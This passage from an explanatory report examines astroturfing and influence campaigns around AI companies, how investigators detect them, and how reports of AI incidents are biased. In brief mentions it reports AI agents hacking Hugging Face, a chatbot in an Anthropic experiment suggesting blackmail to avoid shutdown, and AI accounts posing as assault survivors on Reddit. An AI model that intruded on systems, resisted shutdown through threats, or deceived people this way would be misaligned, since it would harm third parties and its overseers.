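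Calvin replied that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. He wrote that one could perhaps have argued OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had asked only about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. He objected to handing over private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said OpenAI never answered his side's formal objection, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon's account of a negotiation. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had been in contact and had been civil.

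Johnston also received a subpoena, both personally and through his organisation, the Midas Project. He wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said that complying with the actual demand would have revealed every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon responded that the Midas Project was newly formed and had campaigned for the outcome Musk wanted.

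Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed that any of this was routine. Encode was not a party to the lawsuit but had filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers the court its view of a legal question. Page said the brief already included information about funding. Three other nonprofits he knew of had received subpoenas without filing any brief. All three had criticised the restructuring and had also publicly criticised Musk. Page had worked with several of them, so he wasn't neutral, but anyone can check what they filed and published.

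OpenAI could legitimately ask whether a competitor had secretly paid for a campaign against it. Readers should know about such an interest, and a subpoena, unlike a rumour, can produce evidence of it. But demanding every document about SB 53 was a poor way to find out whether Musk had funded the nonprofits. Kwon had inferred a connection mainly because they and Musk wanted the same thing, which the nonprofits' own reasons explain well enough. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another critic, said that OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose and that her organisation works on philanthropy.

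OpenAI had even weaker grounds for suspecting the chair of CANI, a group opposed to the restructuring, of ties to Musk. The Decoder reports that the company was suspicious because the chair lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners of the house were an elderly couple.

It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought it plausible that aggressive lawyers had acted without close supervision. Either way, the demands made criticism more expensive, since a group with three employees has to pay for a lawyer. They could also discourage people inside AI companies from confiding in such groups, because a later subpoena might expose their messages.

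Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made the strongest criticism from someone with a reason to stay silent. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He also thought Musk really was out to get the company.

OpenAI also kept pursuing Musk himself, and in April it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate his efforts to block its restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). PBS reports that a jury later threw out his lawsuit. Musk's defeat doesn't show that the nonprofits were working for him, or that their objections to the restructuring were wrong.

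### Warnings dismissed as marketing

People also question the motives of AI companies that warn about their own technology. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes suspicions that these companies want to make their products sound powerful, distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism, or get rules that only large companies can satisfy.

Alexander, who takes the danger seriously, thinks all three are clearly false. He points out that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. He adds that some executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic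 existed, while he had no job in the technology industry.

Amodei, like Evan Hubinger, worried about AI before there was money in it, which is strong evidence that he is sincere about the general danger. It is weaker evidence about his choice of remedies, because a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, judged his proposals relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Readers can check that criticism against what Anthropic does, without guessing what Amodei privately believes.

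Suspicion of motives also applies to reassurances. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, isn't worried about extinction, and according to Alexander he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. An executive can profit by calling AI safe, since frightened customers and governments might restrict it. A reader who rejects every warning from people with a stake should reject their reassurances too, and look for evidence elsewhere.

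Dismissing a company's warnings as marketing is least convincing when its product has harmed someone outside the company. In the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, the target was a separate company with its own servers to examine. A cynic could treat the story as an advertisement for the agents' skill, but the intrusion would be a failure even if it impressed OpenAI's customers.

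## Proven and probable astroturfing in AI

Some accusations of astroturfing are correct. Two older cases from outside AI were solidly proven, because government investigators established who had organised the posts.

In October 2013 Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung's local subsidiary NT$10 million, then about $340,000, for secretly paying people to praise Samsung phones on web forums and criticise those of HTC, a Taiwanese rival. The commission also fined two marketing firms. Leaked documents had exposed the scheme that spring. So technology companies sometimes pay for complaints about a competitor's product.

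The other case concerns the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The commission received more than 22 million public comments on the plan, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fakes, through contractors who were supposed to recruit real supporters but mostly used people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million in support of net neutrality, under invented names. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud in their campaign.

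Most people who investigate astroturfing about AI have no legal powers and rely on what is publicly visible online. This can be enough to show that accounts are fake or that somebody is tracking the links they post, but it seldom shows who paid.

### Accounts that defended Nvidia

In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence believed Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of accounts soon defended him, objecting that the report used anonymous sources and had too little evidence. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified them as part of a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*, Huang admitted the affair that weekend. The reported admission didn't settle whether the woman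 was a spy, but if Yildirim's account is correct, the accounts had been casting doubt on a report that was at least partly true.

The network began posting about Nvidia in November 2025 and has done so thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Its main subject was export controls, the rules that limit which AI chips American companies can sell to China. It also attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety and dismissed calls to slow the industry down. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times in total to Chris McGuire, a former White House security official who wants stricter controls. They posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and an artist who sketches in pencil.

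Several kinds of evidence suggest that the accounts weren't independent. Six of them wrote, in nearly the same words, that Huang had made clear in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips weren't going to China. One account sent a congresswoman the same reply three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States, but for nearly all of those it warned that the location "may not be accurate", which suggests that they connected through a service that hides a user's location. An American who values privacy may get the same warning, so it is weak evidence about any one account but much stronger evidence about some 300 accounts that also share phrases and causes. The network's other causes included support for the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war, which is an unusual interest for so many Nvidia supporters to share.

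Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. This does not establish who hired the operators. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. Nvidia gained from the posts, but so did its shareholders and anyone else who wanted to sell its chips in China.

Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, an organisation run by Tyler Johnston that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Tom's Hardware describes the organisation as an AI safety nonprofit, and it campaigns to hold AI companies to account, so it has a stake in finding campaigns like this one. Model Republic linked to archived copies of many of the posts, which readers can check. Nvidia's reply also partly confirms that the accounts exist, but not who ran them.

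Huang also had many defenders who were not sockpuppets. After he resigned on 12 November, Elon Musk and several other well-known executives signed an open letter demanding his return, according to *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement* (Pearl, 2026). He was back 11 days after resigning, according to *The extremely sordid resurrection of Jensen Huang* (Needham, 2026).

### Tracing paid links to Urban Legend

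Six days after the report on the Nvidia accounts, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described a different kind of campaign, in which real people with large followings posted links without saying that anyone was paying them. Its author, Philip Dowdell, concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money through Urban Legend, a marketing firm. He worked backward from the links:

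1. He collected posts whose shortened links passed through the same tracking site before reaching an article. Readers rarely notice the detour because it is almost instantaneous. The tracking address contains a code for the influencer and the campaign, so somebody can count whose followers clicked.
2. He then looked for the tracking site's owner. In 2022 the magazine WIRED had identified a web domain that Urban Legend used for its influencers' links. By 2021 links on that domain were already passing through the same tracking site, and one influencer who used them had confirmed to WIRED that he had a contract with the firm.
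3. Many of the tracked links ended at addresses that named Urban Legend as the source of the visitor. None named another source without also naming Urban Legend.
4. For evidence of payment, he found the firm's terms in an archived copy of its software from December 2023. They promised influencers fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

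Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links. Most were unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns concerned it. These most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's policy on chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Only three of the promoted articles were cautionary about AI.

Some of the articles had probably been bought as well. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles as sponsored. Upward News, which sells editorial advertisements, ran an unsigned piece praising Nvidia's chip sales to China. Somebody created the first Urban Legend link to that piece within two and a half hours of its publication.

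The evidence that Urban Legend ran the links is strong. The evidence that each influencer was paid is slightly weaker, since it relies on general terms from 2023, and Dowdell writes "likely". The evidence about who the clients were is the weakest. One post, labelled as an advertisement, named Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes as an offshoot of Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it has to name its donors, while Build American AI doesn't have to. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to the Trump adviser David Sacks. Several helped Nvidia, but a redirect can't show who ordered them. Urban Legend, which sometimes runs campaigns that conflict with each other,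 declined to comment.

The claim grew firmer as other outlets repeated it. Radauskas (2026) kept the word "allegedly" in the summary of *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. According to the summary of *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026), over 80 influencers were paid to push Nvidia's exports, but only some of the campaigns were about those exports. Both articles credit Model Republic's investigation, so neither independently confirms it. WIRED's work is better support because it had described Urban Legend's methods four years earlier. According to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, WIRED also reported that Build American AI was paying influencers to champion American AI and present China's as a threat.

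In January 2026, the day after President Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, conservative influencers began praising the decision. Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, telling them that they had copied Nvidia's talking points so closely that they "all made the same spelling error". A shared mistake is good evidence that people copied one text. Mast also said that the influencers were paid, but a shared spelling error doesn't prove that, because unpaid supporters copy slogans too.

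Hidden payments also occur outside AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that one left-wing influencer received money from at least seven politicians or groups supporting them, and did not always tell his viewers.

### A news site without reporters

In early 2026 Michael Chen, a purported reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus, emailed Encode, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, about an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had also approached it for an article on "anti-AI radicalism".

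Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly so, and three articles as human-written. The site's code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Public records of the editing process showed that the problems an automated reviewer raised were typically all resolved within 44 seconds, and that somebody published the article about 10 seconds later. The site published 42 of the articles even though the reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

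About 15% of the articles were about AI. They criticised Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed activists' rhetoric for violence against OpenAI. One article attacked John Sherman, a safety advocate, and reported that the site had contacted every client of his video firm to ask whether they would keep working with him. At least one person, a Harvard professor, seems to have answered the site's questions in good faith. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with the site.

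Johnston suspects that OpenAI's political allies paid for the AI coverage, but the connection is indirect. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, the president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site's articles often matched the interests of Novus's clients, which included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its main funders.

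The client list is public, but the rest of the link between Acutus and Leading the Future is inferred. It requires that Novus runs the site, that Targeted Victory is the client that wanted the AI articles, and that it wanted them for Leading the Future and not for somebody else. If each of those is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. Linking the site to OpenAI itself takes a further inference, since Brockman's donations aren't the company's. Futurism called the links "not a smoking gun", whereas PauseAI, which the site had attacked, presented OpenAI as the likely backer. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from Acutus, which published nothing new after the story broke.

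### A half-hidden sponsor and a fake extremist

OpenAI's part in a California child-safety campaign is much better documented. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 the company and the nonprofit Common Sense Media announced a joint proposal to make AI companies check users' ages and protect those under 18. A coalition then formed to promote it. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state that month, gives the coalition's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child-safety advocates.

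The coalition used a shorter version of its name when it asked people for support. The San Francisco Standard found that its website and its messages to child-safety groups left OpenAI out, and that several groups joined without knowing of the connection. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI was the only funder, and quotes a nonprofit leader who was left with "a very grimy feeling". Futurism adds that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the group. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. Anyone could have found the sponsor in the filing, whereas the owner of the Nvidia accounts is secret. But few people check state records before they reply to an email about protecting children, and this is the clearest case in which an AI company wanted citizens' support and they were not told of its role.

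In another case, according to Obsolete, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of them, and posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before somebody attacked Sam Altman's home. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states that the super PAC funded the accounts to push calls for violence. The Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group, and a connection to an account doesn't necessarily mean that the donors approved its posts. If the connection is real, people who quoted John Doomer as proof that AI's critics are dangerous were quoting an account connected to those critics' opponents.

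### Covert posts on Reddit

In the most certain case, the people responsible confessed. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. They wanted to measure how persuasive a language model could be. Online Tech Tips' *Reddit AI Concerns* recounts that some accounts claimed to be survivors of sexual assault or trauma counsellors, and that members and moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. This was sockpuppetry but not astroturfing for hire, because no client was paying to promote anything. The experiment showed that AI accounts could take part for months in a forum of attentive, argumentative people.

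Companies have a commercial reason to try the same thing. In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to the moderators, sellers of these products were covertly flooding the forum so that chatbots would repeat their claims. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* adds that marketing firms used AI agents to do this, though software wrote the OECD summary. Moderators can't see who paid for the posts, although they can see patterns that ordinary members can't.

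This kind of spam can mislead people who never visit Reddit, since they may ask a chatbot whether a peptide is safe and get a seller's answer. But the ban also stops members who had a bad reaction to a peptide from starting a thread about it there.

### How investigators detect campaigns, and how often they err

Investigators of political propaganda developed most of the methods used in these cases. Timing can expose an operation if its accounts know about an event too early. In 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran between 11:17 and 12:18. CyberScoop reports that a network of accounts posted an AI-generated video of the attack at 12:05, before it had ended. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) judged that the Israeli government or a contractor working closely with it most likely ran the network, but did not call this proved.

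Duplicated text and images are easier to find. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) shows two accounts posting the same reply and picture seconds apart. Account histories can also help. In an operation aimed at Canadians, many accounts and pages dated from about the same month, and one Instagram account had changed its name at least five times, according to CyberScoop. Meta and OpenAI then traced much of the activity to a firm called STOIC, which they could do because they hold user records that outsiders lack.

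Each method can also flag innocent people, such as users who complain on the same day about the same fault, or protesters who share a slogan. Tracking links are routine in advertising, and a renamed account may belong to someone who changed their name after marrying. Several kinds of evidence together are therefore more convincing than a lot of one kind.

Nobody knows the error rates of these methods in ordinary use, because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts. When fakes are rare, even a good method can flag mostly real users. Suppose 200 of a forum's 10,000 accounts are fake, and a test catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real users. It will flag 180 fake accounts and 490 real ones, so 73% of the flagged accounts will be real. An error rate matters less when somebody tests a whole site. Pangram's makers claim that it almost never mistakes human writing for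 AI. Even if it did so once in a hundred articles, it should have flagged about one of Acutus's 94 articles if people had written them all. It flagged about 65 as entirely AI-generated.

Language models weaken searches for duplicated text more than other ways of detecting astroturfing. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million net-neutrality comments that somebody had made from one template by swapping synonyms. A language model could have written each of them from scratch. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had an early model write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and volunteers who tried to pick them out did no better than chance. Operators can now also invent the people who appear to be posting. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead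 of midterms* cites a New York Times count of at least 304 accounts for such influencers on TikTok in 2026.

The redirect method should remain useful for longer because it traces the links used to calculate payment. A firm that pays influencers by the click has to count the clicks, however well a model has written the posts. The method doesn't work when a client pays a flat fee and asks for no links.

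### Which way the known campaigns point

| Case | What the posts or messages did | Evidence of concealment | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accounts | Defended Nvidia, attacked export controls and Anthropic | Strong | Unknown |
| Urban Legend links | Mostly supported the industry or attacked "woke" AI | Strong | Mostly unknown |
| Acutus | Attacked AI regulation and safety advocates | Strong | Inferred, not proved |
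| "John Doomer" and "Doomers are dumb" | Mocked or impersonated AI's critics | Reported by two journalists | Reportedly tied to Build American AI |
| Child-safety coalition | Supported a measure OpenAI backed | Strong for its outreach, but public filings named OpenAI | OpenAI |
| r/biohackers | Promoted peptides and hormones | Moderators' account | Unnamed sellers |
| r/changemyview | Argued about many subjects | Admitted | No commercial client |

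Five of these seven cases mainly helped AI companies or hurt their critics, and none consisted of invented reports that an AI product had failed. The closest were the influencers' attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", which were probably paid criticism of AI products. But readers can test a claim of political slant by using the chatbot, whereas they can't test a stranger's story about a deleted drive. Altman said that other companies had astroturfed OpenAI, but he gave no details, so his remark doesn't count as an example. The HTC case is still the best evidence that companies sometimes pay for complaints about their rivals.

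Safety advocates, who want people to worry about AI, also pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the nonprofit ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. An eight-week fellowship supported online creators on condition that 60% of their output during it was about AI's effects on society. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the institute would spend up to $8 million under its own name. Unlike the Nvidia accounts, these groups acknowledge what they fund, but viewers who miss the sponsor's name are little better informed than if it had been withheld.

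Publicity of this kind can distort reports of real failures. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Most people who saw the new title would have imagined something worse than the experiment's main result.

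The seven cases are a biased sample of astroturfing in AI. Johnston or his organisation uncovered four of them, and he looks for misconduct by AI companies. An equally determined investigator who suspected rivals or safety groups might have found different campaigns. The methods are also better at finding campaigns to change a law, which need many posts, and often links, over many months. They are more likely to miss a smear against a chatbot, which needs only one plausible story from one new account, with no link or repeated text.

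Suppose that investigators discover one in five pro-industry campaigns, but only one in fifty that invent failures. Five discovered pro-industry campaigns would then suggest a total of about 25. If there were also 50 campaigns that invented failures, investigators would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of discovering none. The known cases are therefore a good reason to check who is behind a wave of posts defending an AI company, but they are weak evidence of how many complaints are fake.

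## Collecting incident reports from divided communities

The number of failures in an AI incident database can be too high because some complaints are invented, or too low because users keep quiet, blame themselves or downvote complaints until they are hidden. The undercount may be much larger for one product than for another, and whoever builds the database sees only the reports that remain. Over decades of working with voluntary reports, regulators of medicines and cars have learned to use them to find possible faults, but not to measure how common those faults are.

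### The same failures, different counts

Suppose two AI agents each cause 1,000 failures in a year. One agent has devoted users, while the other's users feel little loyalty. A failure reaches a public database only if the user notices it, blames the product and posts about it, the post stays visible, and the collector accepts it. The invented figures below give the chance of each step for failures that have got that far:

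| Step | Chance, loyal community | Failures left | Chance, less loyal community | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User notices the failure | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
| User blames the product | 0.6 | 300 | 0.8 | 400 |
| User posts about it | 0.3 | 90 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Post stays visible | 0.5 | 45 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Collector accepts it | 0.7 | about 32 | 0.7 | 112 |

Users report about 3% of failures in the loyal community and 11% in the other. The two communities differ by at most a factor of 1.7 at any one step, but these differences multiply to a factor of 3.6 in the final counts. The agent with loyal users could fail about 3,560 times a year and receive 112 reports, the same number as a rival that failed 1,000 times.

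A collector who knew these chances could correct for them, but small errors in the estimates would make the correction unreliable. If each chance in the loyal community could be 0.1 higher or lower, the reporting rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The 32 reports could then represent anywhere from roughly 400 to 3,300 failures.

How likely a failure is to be reported also depends on what kind it is, since users notice deleted files more readily than a gradual decline in quality or a chatbot that encourages a delusion. Most reports in a database can therefore be about deleted files even if bad advice is much more common. A complete list of failures still wouldn't show which product was safer, because a chatbot with ten times as many users will usually have more failures.

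A change in one product's count is easier to interpret than a difference between two products' counts, because the same community files the reports. If monthly reports of an agent deleting files rise from three to thirty while its users, forum rules and press coverage stay about the same, someone should investigate.

### Comparing chatbots on Reddit

Li and colleagues sorted complaints about seven chatbots into NIST's categories and compared the chatbots. They searched 51 Reddit forums and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments from November 2022 to June 2025. GPT-4.1-mini did most of the sorting, and its categories matched the researchers' own in 87% of a test sample. They concluded that each chatbot has its own "risk fingerprint". Compared with the mix of complaints across all seven chatbots, complaints about ChatGPT were more often about safety, those about Gemini about privacy, and those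 about Claude about security and resilience.

This method compares the mix of complaints rather than their number, so ChatGPT doesn't rank last just because it has the most users. But the mix also depends on how each community moderates posts. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 complaints are about reliability and 10 are about safety. If moderators move half of the reliability complaints into a thread that the researchers don't collect, the share about safety rises from 10% to 14%, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous.

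The category names can mislead too. Complaints about Claude under "security and resilience" were more about unstable or interrupted service, which programmers notice immediately, than about hackers. Some of the evidence for risks came from satisfied users. One praised Mistral as "very uncensored", which the researchers reasonably treated as a sign that it produces unsafe content. A user's attitude to a product can therefore determine whether they describe something as a fault or an attraction.

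The researchers could get only top-ranked posts through Reddit's software, and they acknowledge that this could bias their sample toward popular posts. Complaints that fans had voted down would probably be missing. The researchers describe their comparisons as suggestive and don't treat them as evidence of what caused the differences.

The forums that researchers sample can affect their findings as much as the chatbots they study. Zhu and colleagues used two forums devoted to harm from AI, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and about 39% of the posts they classified concerned trouble with self-control, including dependence and relapse. In Li's sample, which came largely from forums where people discuss how to use chatbots, only 6.4% of the reported problems fell under safety, the category that included emotional overreliance. People who post on a forum about chatbot addiction have already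 decided that they have a problem. Neither figure is an estimate of how many users are dependent.

Results can also depend on the length of the period studied. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) measured how the ideas in Reddit posts changed around the release of new models. When the researchers repeated the analysis over shorter periods, the changes for Claude 4 had a correlation as low as 0.30 with the main results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Complaints collected just after a release may therefore be a poor guide to what users will say later. The posts about Grok 3 mixed complaints about wrong answers with complaints about censorship, message limits and Elon Musk, so counting every negative post as a report of failure would partly measure opinions of Musk.

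### How much drug regulators miss

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of medicines to national authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for reactions and counted how many had been reported to the authorities. In the median study, 94% of reactions were unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could represent anywhere from about six to fifty reactions.

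Even serious harm can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the 674 episodes over six years. But staff at an Australian hospital had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Anyone who compared the two places by number of reports would badly underestimate the harm in Canada.

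People sometimes keep quiet because they fear looking foolish for making a controversial claim, according to *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*. A user who thinks a popular chatbot has become worse may have the same fear.

That paper also shows how to learn something from biased reports. It calls the share of events that people report the "reporting coverage". For a particular kind of failure,

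share of reports = share of failures × (coverage for this kind ÷ coverage for all failures).

If people report deleted files more readily than an agent's other failures, deletions make up a larger share of reports than of failures. So if 30 of 300 reports about the agent describe deleted files, deletions are at most 10% of its failures, even when nobody knows how many failures there were. This reasoning doesn't work for a fault that users tend to overlook, such as excessive flattery, because its share of reports could be far below its share of failures.

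### When publicity produces reports

In 2017 New Zealand moved about 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that followed. There were about 6 a month before any press coverage, 25.5 a month around the time of three newspaper stories, and 79 a month while a television channel broadcast four items about unhappy patients. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

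The researchers attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them feel worse or blame it for ordinary symptoms. Some patients with real reactions may also have learned from the news that they could report them. The data don't separate these explanations well. Reports of dizziness, which the broadcasts hadn't mentioned, also rose.

Official warnings can have a similar effect. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* records that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after the problem received attention in 2001, and suggests that such rises may mean doctors have learned what to look for. Researchers call the extra reporting of well-known problems notoriety bias. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake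 inhibitor* warns that this bias can make a side effect look more common while less conspicuous ones go unreported.

News that Claude has got worse, like news of Tesla's phantom braking, could prompt both mistaken complaints and overdue ones. Collectors can partly separate them by recording when the failure happened as well as when the user reported it. A session saved before the news came out is good evidence that the fault already existed, even if the user recognised it only afterwards.

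The FDA, the US drug regulator, tells visitors to its public dashboard that they cannot use reports of drug reactions to estimate how often those reactions occur. Its reasons include missing reports, the effect of publicity and the time a product has been on sale. A patient and a manufacturer may also report the same event, so a single reaction can appear twice.

### Comparing proportions

Regulators still need to decide which of thousands of drugs to investigate, so they look for reactions that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This is disproportionality analysis. The same calculation could help to find faults in AI agents. In the invented example below, a database has 3,200 reports:

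| | Deleted files | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | *a* = 12 | *b* = 188 |
| All other agents | *c* = 30 | *d* = 2,970 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report concerns deleted files for agent X and for the rest:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = (12 × 2,970) / (188 × 30) ≈ 6.3.

*Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* uses a typical rule for deciding when such a ratio deserves attention. There must be at least three reports of the reaction with the drug, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 1. The interval is

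exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)),

which runs from about 3.2 to 12.5 here. Agent X therefore has an incident signal for deleted files.

This method still works when loyalty makes users report fewer failures, provided it reduces reports of every kind of failure by the same proportion. If agent X's users reported half as many failures of every kind, *a* would fall to 6 and *b* to 94. The ratio would still be 6.3, and the lower end of the interval would be about 2.6, but a simple count of reports would make agent X look twice as safe.

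However, loyal users probably don't discount all faults equally. The experiments on loyal customers suggest that they discount moderate faults and react strongly to severe ones. If agent X's users reported every deletion but only half of the other failures, *a* would be 12 and *b* would be 94, and the ratio would double to 12.6 with no additional deletions. Fewer actual failures of other kinds would have the same effect.

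A higher reporting ratio doesn't mean that one drug is more dangerous than another. *QT-related adverse events with ondansetron and olanzapine* compared reports on two anti-nausea treatments and treated its results as hypotheses to test, because nobody knew how many patients had taken each drug or how reporting differed. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, complain that a surge in such studies has caused unjustified alarm and made true signals harder to find. Publishing a ratio for every AI product and every kind of complaint could cause similar confusion.

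### Social media as a source of warnings

A European project called WEB-RADR tested whether Twitter and Facebook could reveal drug side effects sooner than official reports. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) covered 75 drugs and millions of posts from 2012 to 2015. The researchers checked each method against two lists of safety problems that experts had already established.

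The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a real problem above a false lead, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53. VigiBase, an international database of individual case reports, scored between 0.55 and 0.69, which is better but still not very good. At best, the posts revealed 16% of the problems on the larger list before experts had recognised them, compared with 33% for VigiBase. The researchers advised against using social media for broad searches at the expense of other safety work.

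In *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 studies, most of which favoured using social media alongside other sources. Some had found new or unexpected drug reactions on social media, or found reactions earlier. Golder and colleagues argue that researchers on both sides have generalised from particular cases, and that the researchers' choice of drugs and methods may have affected the results. But the review didn't grade the quality of the studies, so the number in favour is weak evidence against WEB-RADR's finding.

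Official reports and social media may catch different problems. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared posts on a patient website with reports to the FDA. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the reports of pain on the website were serious, against 38.2% of those sent to the FDA. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* describes a later analysis that used AI to read 391,461 Reddit discussions about a group of weight-loss and diabetes drugs. The analysis found known side effects and possible new ones, such as menstrual changes, but nobody had verified the events, and the posts couldn't be used to estimate how common they were.

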